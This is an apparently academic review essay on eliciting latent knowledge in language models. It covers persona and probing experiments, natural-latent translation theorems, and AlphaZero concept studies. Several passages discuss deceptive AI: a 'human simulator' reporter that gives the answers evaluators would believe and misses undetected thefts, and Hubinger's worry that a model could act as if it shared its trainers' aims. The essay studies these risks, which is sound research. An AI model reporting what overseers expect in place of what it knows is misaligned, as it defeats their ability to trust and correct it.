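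"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" describes an experiment in which a probe, a small classifier, was trained on the activations of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model. From activations recorded before the model had written anything, the probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful. This fits the idea that the model settles on a kind of speaker before it settles on an answer. In another experiment, fine-tuning a model on true answers to some questions made it more truthful on topics left out of the training. The model could hardly have learned the new facts from the old ones, so it is more likely that fine-tuning made it favour a kind of writer that it already represented.

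In the remaining experiment, Joshi and colleagues used invented arithmetic so that they could control which simulated writers were correct about which operators. They made up operators, gave each one a correct and an incorrect rule, and trained small models on equations from writers who followed one rule or the other. In some data sets, a writer who was correct about one operator tended to be correct about the others. Models trained on these data sets could give correct answers for a writer on an operator they had never seen that writer use. This generalisation failed when correctness on one operator did not predict correctness on another.

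These results support the translation reading because they suggest that fine-tuning can produce truthful answers with a small change to the network. But those answers would rely on a fact about writers, which will mislead wherever reliable people share a mistake. The probing result also shows less about pretraining than the arithmetic result does, because Alpaca was not a base model.

### Whether a base model has anything to elicit

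One argument holds that it is a mistake to look for a direct translator in a base model, because training shaped the whole network to reproduce the processes by which people produce text. Anything researchers find in it will therefore be a human simulator. On this view, the nearest thing to latent knowledge would be a kind of pooled human opinion on a question, which the network computes first and then adjusts to match the particular writer. A researcher might look for it about halfway through the network's layers. "Human" here includes co-authors, editors, the many contributors to an encyclopedia article, and fictional characters as their authors portray them.

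A short story can challenge the idea of pooled opinion. Mara leaves her keys in the hall drawer and goes out. While she is away, her son hangs them on a hook upstairs. Mara's husband, who saw her put the keys away, tells her on the phone that they are in the drawer. She comes home and opens it. The text almost certainly continues by saying that the drawer is empty. Mara and her husband both expect the keys to be there, so a model that predicted the outcome from their opinions would get it wrong.

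It seems simpler for a model to keep one description of the ordinary world and store each story's departures from it than to learn separately what is real in each type of story. Even in a fantasy novel, water is wet and fire burns unless the author indicates otherwise. Training a network to predict text well may therefore favor representing what is true separately from what anyone in the text believes.

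But this doesn't yet give the network knowledge that no person had. Whoever wrote the story knew where the keys were, so a defender of the original argument can reply that the model is simulating the storyteller. The defender can also replace "pooled opinion" with something closer to Bayesian inference. If the training text contains enough evidence for a conclusion, and the conclusion helps with prediction, a large enough model could reach it even if no person has. But then the claim that there is nothing to elicit no longer holds in general, and the remaining dispute is about how often models reach such conclusions.

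A model's claims about the real world might be hard to recognise. To predict text, a network needs many organised bodies of claims that apply only in the right setting, such as Catholic doctrine, vampire lore and the rules of chess, and it might store claims about the real world in much the same way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) hypothesise that future methods that search for knowledge without labels will still have difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

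### Text that nobody made up

The broader reply to the simulation argument is that much of what appears in a document didn't come from its author's head. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a list in which each line has the product of two prime numbers followed by the two primes. The person who writes the line "8633, 89, 97" can pick two primes and multiply them, but the model gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. This is feasible for small numbers, but no known method is practical for very large ones, even though multiplying the primes stays easy. A list that pairs passwords with their hashes (scrambled versions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse) poses the same problem when the hash comes first.

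Science papers and news reports contain less contrived cases of text that the writer couldn't have predicted. A scientist copies the numbers in a results section from an instrument, and perhaps nobody could have predicted them. A reporter can write that a bridge collapsed without having been able to predict the collapse. A programmer may paste in code and its output without having known what the output would be, so the best way to predict the output is to work out what the code does. A newspaper's later correction depends on what actually happened, so a model that tracked only the first reporter's belief would predict it poorly. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever with saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes that produced it.

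A base model has to predict people's mistakes, which can require more understanding than making them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person, errors included. Predicting those errors correctly doesn't mean she is prone to them herself. Someone inventing nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, but a listener would have to know a great deal about the speaker to give the correct next word a 20% probability before hearing it. Prediction is also harder because a writer may spend hours on a verse, while the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of layers.

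*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. Critics in the comments objected that the two are hardly comparable, since neither has a fixed level of difficulty. Yudkowsky clarified that he was answering people who thought a system trained on human text could not become more capable than the people who wrote it, and that his point was that the incentive to improve doesn't stop at the human level. That narrower claim seems right, and most of his critics accepted it.

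A more important objection is that the essay's title makes a claim about what the trained networks are, while its arguments concern what training rewards. A loss that would reward factoring huge numbers does not produce a network that can factor them. Gradient descent finds whatever improvements the network's size, its layers and the data allow, and some of these are surely crude imitation. The reply also leaves room for simulation, because the actress does play the part, and if you ask her character a question, you get the character's answer. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect that a good predictor represents more than the speaker believes, but not that its output will include this extra information.

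### Knowledge that no author had

Several of these examples involve facts that somebody knew. The person who typed the two primes knew them, and so did the scientist who copied the numbers from the instrument. An example of knowledge that no author had would need a conclusion that follows from the text but isn't stated in it.

Suppose one person's diary mentions a storm that kept every ferry in harbour on 3 March. In an unrelated court transcript, a witness says that he crossed by ferry that afternoon. A model that has learned from both texts can infer that the witness's statement was false, which helps it predict how the cross-examination goes. The diarist knew nothing about the trial, and the lawyers may never have seen the diary. The witness presumably knew that his statement was false, though if he was confused about the date, nobody knew. In either case, the people questioning him lacked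 this knowledge, which is the kind that matters for ELK.

Scattered errors can have a similar effect without any such inference. Suppose 30% of people get a sum right and the other 70% divide evenly among fourteen wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has 5%, so the right one stands out even though most people were wrong. If everyone makes the same mistake, the true answer appears nowhere, so counting answers won't help and the model would need to do the sum.

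In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues ran an experiment close to Yudkowsky's example of the results section. They paired abstracts of recent neuroscience papers with versions with altered findings. A model counted as correct if it gave the real abstract the higher probability. Language models averaged about 81% correct and human experts about 63%. Base models did better than their chat versions, so the ability came from pretraining, and later training seems to have made it harder to use.

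This is some evidence that predictors pick up regularities in a literature that individual experts miss. It doesn't show that the models had any knowledge that would surprise the field. Choosing between two abstracts is easier than stating a new result, and the altered versions may have been slightly less coherent for reasons that have little to do with neuroscience. The models could also have combined many weak hints from different published papers. Still, a simulated neuroscientist of ordinary ability would score about 63%, and the models beat the experts at guessing results they had not seen. That does not fit well with the strict claim that a base model contains only what some human believes.

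### Asking for a better author

If a base model predicts authors, the obvious way to get its best answer is to put a well-informed author in the prompt, as the cloud physicist's byline did for the aircraft trails. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a limit of this method in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A perfect prediction of an expert's text contains what that expert would plausibly write, including any mistakes.

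In 1980, most doctors wrongly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that a bacterium causes many of them. A very capable base model trained only on text from before 1980 could learn enough from case records to give infection a 70% probability. But if the prompt introduced the world's leading gastroenterologist, writing in 1980, the model's completion would still give stress and acid as the cause. A more eminent author would not help, because the whole profession shared the error.

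A date in the prompt might make the model's own conclusion affect its output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a 70% probability to infection being the true cause of a disease, and the prompt is the opening of a medical textbook from 2005. The model might estimate an 80% chance that doctors will have discovered the cause by then if it is infection, and a 2% chance that the textbook will blame infection if it isn't. The probability that the textbook names infection is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 57%. The model's conclusion affects this prediction because later authors are likely to have learned the truth. This is also a sign of latent knowledge in the sense that Christiano and colleagues suggested, since the prediction reflects the consequences of a fact that the model's simulated experts of 1980 deny.

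The model also has to judge where the document came from. Text written before 1980 includes stories set in the future but no genuine textbook from 2005, so a capable predictor may treat the prompt as fiction and continue it with whatever a novelist would invent. More supporting detail in the prompt could make the date more convincing, but careful novelists also supply such detail, so the model could still treat the prompt as fiction.

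The persona-mixture researchers stress that a few traits fit a large range of people, so two runs from the same description may continue as two different people. They recommend using a long life story or a sample of the person's own speech. For a question like the one about ulcers, the added detail can make the model's expert more specific without making the expert better informed.

Hubinger and colleagues see a further problem with prompts that ask for more than people can do. Suppose a document shows abilities that a human author would display once in 10,000 cases and an AI author once in ten. Even if the model initially assigns only a 1% probability to an AI author, Bayes' rule raises it to about 91%. The best continuation is then what that AI would write. The AI might be much better informed than any human, but the model has to infer its aims as well as its knowledge, and they worry that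 the AI it simulates could deceive people.

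## When one model's concepts can be translated into another's

A predictor can infer that a thief has taken the diamond, but that information can be hard to extract if none of the predictor's internal variables corresponds to anything a person would call a diamond. The translation reading assumes that such correspondences exist and are easy to find. Its main theoretical support is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners of the same world arrive at the same high-level concepts.

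Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, explains the idea with trees. A tree contains an enormous amount of detail, such as the position of every molecule, but almost none of it helps predict things far away, because the motion of the air in between drowns it out. Some facts, such as the tree's size and species, still help, and the concept "tree" summarises them. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about an object that matters far away, and that summary stays much the same however one defines "far away". A network can't pass the position of every molecule from layer to layer, so one that predicts well will probably pass on the summary instead.

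A learner with unlimited capacity would not need a concept of a tree. Wentworth imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. It could predict anything about the trees, but it would contain them only in the way the forest itself does, and someone would still have to specify which molecules make up a tree. A model can therefore predict well without its concepts being easy to translate. A commenter on the post added that shared concepts come from both the world and the learner's inductive bias. Brains and image networks both seem to have a concept of a tree, and neither seems to have one that covers heads and thumbs but no other body part. According to the commenter, this is because both favour patterns that recur and are localised in space and time. A learner without those biases might divide the same forest into different concepts.

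### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states part of the hypothesis mathematically. Two models can make identical predictions while using completely different internal variables, so matching predictions don't by themselves imply shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell look for extra conditions under which they do.

Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin that look alike. One kind lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. Somebody picks a coin at random, flips it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon, and records the morning results as X₁ and the afternoon results as X₂. The kind of coin isn't recorded. It is a latent variable, usually written Λ, which a model includes to explain what it observes.

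A latent variable mediates between the two records if they are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Once someone knows the kind of coin, the morning's flips give them no more information about the afternoon's. Without that knowledge, 700 heads in the morning would be a strong reason to expect many heads in the afternoon.

A latent variable is redundant if each record alone is enough to work it out:

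Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. For the coins, both functions can be "check whether more than 500 flips came up heads". This rule can in principle pick the wrong kind, but the probability is below one in 10³⁷.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any one region is enough to estimate the temperature of the whole, and someone who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about the motions of molecules in one region from those in a distant region.

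Variables that fail are easy to find. The table measures each failure in bits. H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y given X, is the average number of bits needed to tell someone who knows X what Y is.

| Candidate variable | Dependence it leaves between morning and afternoon | Uncertainty about it given only the afternoon flips |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of coin | 0 bits | Practically 0 bits |
| The complete list of morning flips | 0 bits | About 881 bits |
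| A constant, such as "it is a coin" | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The list of morning flips mediates trivially, because someone who has the whole list can't learn anything further from it. But it includes the order of the heads and tails, which nobody could reconstruct from the afternoon. Anyone can recover the constant from either record, but it doesn't explain why a morning with many heads goes with an afternoon with many heads.

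### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. They assume that both agents assign the same probabilities to the two records, but not necessarily to other observations. They also assume that each agent's latent variable mediates between the records, as it should if the agent's model explains how the records are connected. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

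Suppose Alice's variable is the kind of coin. Bob has never heard of the two kinds, so he keeps a tally of the morning's heads. His tally also mediates between the morning and afternoon flips, since once the total is known, the order of the morning flips gives no further information about the afternoon. Alice's variable is a simple function of Bob's, because if the tally is above 500, the coin is the 70% kind. The reverse translation fails because knowing the kind of coin leaves about 5.9 bits of uncertainty about the tally.

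The general proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Alice's variable is redundant, so that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of Bob's variable therefore goes with a single value of Alice's, so hers is a function of his.

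Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob can use either the complete morning record or the complete afternoon record as his latent variable, because each mediates. If Alice's variable has to be a function of anything Bob might use, it has to be a function of each record on its own, which is the definition of redundancy. If Alice had chosen the list of morning flips and Bob the kind of coin, his variable would have left 881 bits of hers undetermined.

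To apply this to a reporter, let Alice be the person asking questions and Bob the predictor. If a human concept is redundant across two parts of the world, and the predictor's variables account for the connection between those parts, then some function of the predictor's variables gives the value of the human concept, however strange those variables are. The proof doesn't use the assumption that Alice's variable mediates, so the human concept needn't explain everything that links the two parts. This helps because ordinary concepts seldom do. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" leaves out most of what connects the state of the vault in one hour with its state in the next.

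### How much error the theorem allows

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem's conclusion weakens gradually as the approximation gets worse. If Bob's variable leaves a dependence of ε₁ bits between two records, and each record leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

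Wentworth and Lorell's worked example has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the results (whether heads or tails came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree unless the bias is very close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The bias mediates exactly, so ε₁ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives roughly 0.04 bits, so the guarantee is somewhat loose here but still useful.

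The median is not a natural latent, though. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias, and the median captures less than one of those bits. Someone whose only concept was "mostly heads" would be guaranteed a way to translate it from the model of a person who thinks in biases, but there would be no guarantee that the bias could be translated from "mostly heads".

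The guarantee is weak when there is little data. If each batch of the 70% or 30% coin had only ten flips, one batch would leave about 0.32 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin. The theorem would then allow up to 0.64 bits of uncertainty about a variable that contains only one bit.

A more serious problem for a reporter is that these errors are averages. Suppose "the diamond is in the vault" and "a careful observer would believe that the diamond is in the vault" differ in truth value in one situation out of 10,000. Knowing whether one is true then leaves at most about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the other. A translation that is accurate to within 0.002 bits could give either statement, and the cases where they differ are the undetected thefts that the reporter is meant to catch.

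### What the theorem leaves open

Two parts of the world don't always have a natural latent. In the exact case, they have one only if some quantity can be computed from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also a strong one for ELK. A person and the SmartVault's predictor agree about what happens when a thief walks in through the door, but they disagree about what the camera will show after an obscure sequence of actions, which is why the predictor is built. The theorem could still apply if they agree about a narrower set of observations that gives the word "diamond" its meaning. But someone would have to show that a translation based on those observations remains correct where the person's predictions fail.

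Even if the map exists, it may be hard to compute, because the theorem measures information, not the number of steps needed to extract it. If Bob encrypted his tally of heads, the encrypted tally would still mediate, because encryption loses no information, and Alice's variable would still be a function of it. But without the key, Alice might never be able to compute that function. Training is unlikely to produce encryption, since a network's later layers have to use what its earlier layers produce. But those layers need only the quantities that help predict the video, and a question about the diamond may require some other combination that takes many steps to compute.

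Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", and they leave the agents the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. Training a reporter is supposed to do that work. But even if a variable is present in the predictor and simple to compute, the trained reporter may not use it.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth considered that last difficulty in 2020, in a setting that resembles ELK. *Alignment By Default* describes how an AI system could come to pursue human values without any special technique. Developers first train a network to predict a lot of data, and the network forms a simple internal representation of human values because that helps it predict people. They then train a system that has access to this network, using an imperfect measure of what people want. The easiest way for the system to do well might be to use the network's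 existing representation of human values.

He thought there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10–20% chance that the later training would use it. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. These were personal guesses, made before nearly all of today's language models existed. He was optimistic about shared concepts but still expected the plan to fail, mainly because he doubted that the later training would use them.

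Any procedure for collecting data on what people want is only a proxy for what they want, so a system that models the procedure will fit the data better than one that models human values. Wentworth hoped the data might be so noisy that the system would not learn the procedure and would instead use the concept of human values as a good enough approximation. The data would have to be accurate enough to direct the system to human values but too noisy to reveal the details of how people had collected it. He warned that there might be no data that meets both requirements. For most objectives developers use in practice, he expected even a little data to be enough to distinguish the objective from human values.

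In the comments, Wentworth said he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves. ELK involves only questions about such things, like a diamond, which are easier in that respect than questions about values. But the worry about the labelling procedure still applies to ELK, since a human simulator is a model of the process that produced the labels.

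Evan Hubinger objected, also in the comments, that a network may learn a concept as part of its picture of the world without acting on it. He thought shared concepts might even make deception more likely, since a system with an accurate idea of what its trainers want can better act as if it wanted the same thing.

### What people believe is also a concept

Another commenter, Chris Leong, raised the objection that matters most for text-trained models. He wrote that a system that is very good at prediction will probably have a concept of human values, but also a concept of what people say about values, and perhaps a separate one for each of several groups. If the training data come from what people say, the concepts of what people say will fit the data better than the concept of human values. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural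 abstraction hypothesis is true.

The same problem appears in the mathematics. Suppose a collector believes her diamond is in the vault. She tells a friend so on Monday and renews the insurance on Tuesday. Either action is good evidence of her belief, and the belief explains why the two go together, so it is roughly a natural latent for her behaviour on the two days. Whether the diamond really is in the vault might be a natural latent for a different pair of observations, such as the readings of two independent weight sensors under the pedestal.

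Wentworth and Lorell prove that two natural latents for the same pair of observations are equivalent, meaning each is a function of the other. There is no such result for different pairs of observations. The theorem can therefore apply separately to the fact and to the belief, guaranteeing that a good predictor's variables determine both. This helps both the direct translator, which needs the fact, and the human simulator, which needs the belief.

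Training on text may even favour what people believe over what is true. If a thief replaced the diamond with a perfect replica and nobody noticed for thirty years, every catalogue, guidebook and visitor's letter from those years would describe a diamond in the vault. Each of these documents would show what people believed. The theft would leave a trace only in documents such as the thief's letters or the record of a later sale, and there might be only two or three of those among thousands. Representing both the belief and the fact would help a network predict all the documents well, but far more of its training examples would depend on the belief.

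Nobody's opinion affects what a weight sensor records, so developers of a network trained on sensor readings might distinguish the two concepts by looking for a variable that connects observations no human belief could have connected. Text contains few such observations. Leong suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say before the later training begins, though he doubted it would work.

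### When human concepts are missing

In the cases so far, the predictor has contained the human concept in some form. Christiano and colleagues worry that it might not. They arrived at this problem by considering a scheme in which people replace their own model of the world with whichever model best predicts the data. People would still need to label examples, so the new model would have to contain something they recognise as a diamond. The best model might have no such variable, or it might have one called "diamond" that now means something else, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

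Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the program that runs our universe, together with enough computing power to run it. The program would predict everything, but we would still have to work out which parts of it correspond to people and diamonds. They suspect that the right correspondence might be obvious once found, and that finding it could take far less time than discovering the program. They want a procedure that would recognise the right correspondence for any predictor, but they don't have one.

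Christiano and colleagues think that a predictor which reasons about atoms would be comparatively easy to handle, because people can trace how atoms make up solid objects. A predictor might also use higher-level concepts than people do, such as forecasting history from principles about the spread of ideas that never refer to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about mismatches with no clean description, in which rules of thumb about how to think are mixed with beliefs about the world, or in which a mass of correlations captures something real without forming any hierarchy. They also say that more optimistic accounts are plausible. In 2021, they couldn't tell whether matching the two sets of concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

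The translation theorem is of only limited help in answering this. Bob's latent variable can be the predictor's entire internal state, and if that state accounts for the connection between two parts of the world, the theorem applies however disorganised the state is. The human concept is then a function of several billion numbers. Whether gradient descent finds that function depends on how complicated it is, and the earlier comparison of what each reporter has to learn depended on the same complexity.

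A model trained on text seems better protected, because it can't predict human sentences without keeping human concepts somewhere. Christiano and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they treat the ability to predict people's answers as a sign that a model understands the question. But they point out that the predictor with alien principles of history would also be good at predicting what individuals say. If it reasons very differently from those individuals, it may use human concepts only to model them.

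The obsolete concept of miasma shows how this could happen. For centuries, many doctors believed that miasma, or bad air, caused epidemics. A model trained on medical writing from every period needs this concept to continue a letter by an eighteenth-century physician, and it needs the concept of viruses to predict the records of a modern hospital. It would contain the older concept without using it to predict who will fall ill. Christiano and colleagues use miasma to ask what would count as an honest answer. If ten guests catch flu at a party, they would accept "miasma was present", since something real accounts for the pattern that the word was meant to explain. If someone poisoned the guests one by one, they think the answer should be no, even though a believer in miasma would infer that it was present. A model that had the concept only as part of its representation of how old physicians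 thought would answer yes in both cases, as the believer would.

Ordinary physical concepts such as "diamond" probably survive better in text-trained models than concepts like "miasma", the bad air once blamed for disease. Jewellers, thieves and physicists all use the word "diamond" successfully, so a network can predict their writing more efficiently by using one concept both for the stone itself and for what people think about it. This argument is weaker for things that people describe badly, which may include much of what a system more capable than its trainers would have to report.

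### Interpretations that fit by construction

Even a reporter that only translates might translate wrongly. In logic, an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word of a language, and many different interpretations can usually make the same set of sentences true. Training a reporter resembles a search for an interpretation. The evaluator supplies answers about diamonds and thieves, and gradient descent searches for a mapping from those words to the predictor's activations that makes the answers true. This procedure doesn't require "diamond" to refer to whatever the predictor uses to track diamonds.

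Some wrong interpretations fit the labels by chance. Suppose a predictor has 10,000 yes-or-no features that are unrelated to the question and equally likely to be on or off. With ten labelled examples, about ten of these features will match every label. With twenty, there is only about a 1% chance that even one will. But if the reporter can also combine features, for instance by answering "yes" whenever two of them agree, about 48 of the roughly 50 million possible pairs will match all twenty labels. More labels would eliminate these pairs too, and a preference for simple functions would help. But the number of possible combinations grows very quickly, and a large network has far more than 10,000 features.

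More labels don't rule out an interpretation that makes the evaluator right every time. A reporter could interpret "the diamond is in the vault" as referring to the predictor's variable for whether a person would think so, and it would then give the human simulator's answers. A more elaborate reporter could first predict the evaluator's answer and then construct a meaning for the words that makes it true. Its dictionary would change with each question and contain no information about the predictor's conclusions. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar danger in trying to read a network's internal variables directly. If matching the variables to human concepts is more complicated than the predictor itself, a reporter can essentially "make up" the structure people are looking for.

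We can narrow the choice by requiring more of an interpretation than correct answers. People know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and that they come from the earth's mantle, and Christiano and colleagues consider searching for any function of the predictor's variables that behaves as these facts imply. The conditions for a natural latent could serve as a further filter, because a feature that matches the labels by accident is unlikely to be recoverable from two separate parts of the predictor's input. But a feature that tracks whether people believe there is a diamond in the vault passes both tests, since people believe that diamonds are rare and hard, and their beliefs show up in many parts of the input.

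Christiano and colleagues propose to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A diamond that is in the room after ten minutes is usually still there after eleven, so any acceptable reporter's answers will fit this pattern. For a direct translator, the explanation might be very simple: the predictor has one neuron for the diamond's presence at ten minutes, another for its presence at eleven, and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit the pattern because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If developers could measure that difference, they could penalise the simulator even where its answers are perfect. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues called this probably their most exciting approach, but admitted that they had no good account of what a "reason" for consistency is. The approach would also have to handle a complication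 that their example leaves out, which is that a text-trained model may well have one neuron for what a person believes at ten minutes and another for what the person believes at eleven, with an equally strong connection between them.

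## Human concepts in systems trained without human text

A language model could have a concept of a diamond because the category is useful for predicting the world, or because people have written the word millions of times. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that the first reason would be enough. Experiments on language models can't test this, because both reasons always apply to them, but experiments on systems trained without human text can.

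The best-known example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and choose a move. Gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and how the games ended. The network starts from random weights and is trained on no human games. People contributed only the rules, the training procedure and the network's design, in which each layer keeps the shape of the board.

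### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether AlphaZero's network contains the concepts people use to talk about chess. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts, including mobility, king safety and an overall score for the position, from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had hand-coded their knowledge of the game. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as forks, pins and various pawn arrangements.

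For each concept, they trained linear probes, which predict the concept's value from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on positions it had not seen. They did this at all 20 layers and at many points in AlphaZero's million training steps. They also trained probes on the raw board, because some concepts, such as the number of pieces, can be read directly from the board without the network.

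Probes could read many of the concepts, including some complicated ones. After 64,000 training steps, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer onwards. Another probe could detect whether the opponent could deliver checkmate if it were their turn, so the network represents some consequences of moves not yet made. The concepts appeared in a recognisable order, and a second training run from a different random start gave much the same results.

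| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learned most of what it would learn about material, the total value of each side's pieces |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings became its preferred moves |
| From about 32,000 | Many concepts became much easier to read, and king safety, threats and mobility began to help predict its evaluations |
| About 128,000 | The probes' accuracy on Stockfish's overall score levelled off, and the network's piece values came close to the usual ones |

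This is good evidence for natural abstraction, since nothing in the training rewarded AlphaZero for resembling people. But the choice of concepts made it more likely that they would be found in AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers included king safety and mobility because they help to estimate who is winning, and AlphaZero's network learns to estimate the same thing. The results therefore support the claim that different systems find similar intermediate quantities when they work on the same problem. They are weaker evidence about concepts that people have for other reasons, such as an elegant combination or a cowardly draw.

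The probes also give a rough idea of how much a translator has to learn about a network that has concepts but no words. Suppose a probe uses 100 of a layer's 16,384 activations. Specifying which ones takes about 875 bits, and giving each an 8-bit weight takes another 800. Describing a single concept this way takes about 1,675 bits, far more than a 20-bit pointer to an existing concept.

### What the probes missed

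Probes read some concepts poorly at every layer, a few with accuracy near zero. Most of these involve pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop. AlphaZero may still represent them, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, and the information may be spread over more activations than a probe with few weights can use. Probes for threats and for the balance between different kinds of pieces worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones. The network may use these quantities to compute something else and then discard them, in which case a reporter attached to the last layer would have little to translate.

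McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over, so its evaluation doesn't need to allow for a half-finished one. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the rest of the exchange. The two programs have nearly the same concept of a good position, and the difference in how they search explains why they disagree in this kind of situation.

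This is a mild case of ontology mismatch that would be hard to notice from the probe's average accuracy. The researchers could find it because Stockfish calculates the correct label for any position, but developers of the SmartVault would have no such program.

AlphaZero also didn't always share people's opinions, even though it shared concepts with them. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can reply with the Berlin defence. Players long considered this slightly worse than the usual reply, until Kramnik, a co-author of the study, made it fashionable at the top level. Of four AlphaZero networks trained from different random starts, two gave the Berlin defence about 90% probability and two preferred the traditional reply. Suppose developers had trained a reporter on the judgments of grandmasters from before Kramnik's time and attached it to one of the first two networks. A direct translator would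 have reported that the Berlin defence was fine, while a human simulator would have called it inferior.

Such a simulator would have had to learn about grandmasters entirely from the labels. AlphaZero plays against itself, and both players see the whole board, so a concept like "a move that a tired club player would overlook" doesn't help it win. Programs that predict the moves of human players at a given strength learn from human games. AlphaZero learned many of the concepts a translator needs, but self-play gave it no use for a model of the evaluator, whereas a language model learns both. The chess results therefore make honest reporting look more feasible, but they don't show that it is likely in a text-trained model.

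### Teaching grandmasters a new concept

The probes could find only concepts that someone had already programmed. McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any labels. Some patterns were easy to interpret, such as one that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can reach each square, but the researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

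Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior sequences from the same position. They then solved for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred sequences consistently scored higher, using as few activations as possible. Each direction was a candidate concept without a name or an explanation.

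Most candidate concepts were of no use to a person, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checking whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in other examples. Second, they tested whether the concept was new by comparing it with patterns in human games and in AlphaZero's own games. They kept concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better.

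Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first chose moves in positions illustrating the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices there, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance about one time in 16. Practice alone could raise that chance, and the main text describes no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices. The experiment is encouraging but too small to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

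In the journal version, Schut and colleagues (2025) describe the work as a complete example of finding knowledge unique to a machine and teaching it to people. The work suggests that people can understand some concepts absent from human play. But the method required access to the network's activations, a search for candidate directions, two rounds of filtering and some of the best chess players in the world. Training a reporter on questions and answers would not have provided any of these. Nobody could have written the questions, since the concepts had no names, and the grandmasters learned them from examples instead of descriptions.

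Checking was also unusually easy in chess, because stronger moves win more games. If an AI system expected a theft for reasons involving a concept that people lacked, a reporter might still translate the conclusion that the diamond will be gone. Explaining the reasons would be more like training the grandmasters.

### Comparing pictures with captions

Chess is a small domain with fixed rules. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious claim, that networks trained on very different kinds of data are converging on one way of representing reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality that casts them.

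Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. Because the two lists are not directly comparable, the researchers found the ten pictures closest to each picture and the ten captions closest to its caption, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. A score of 1 means that the two sets always match.

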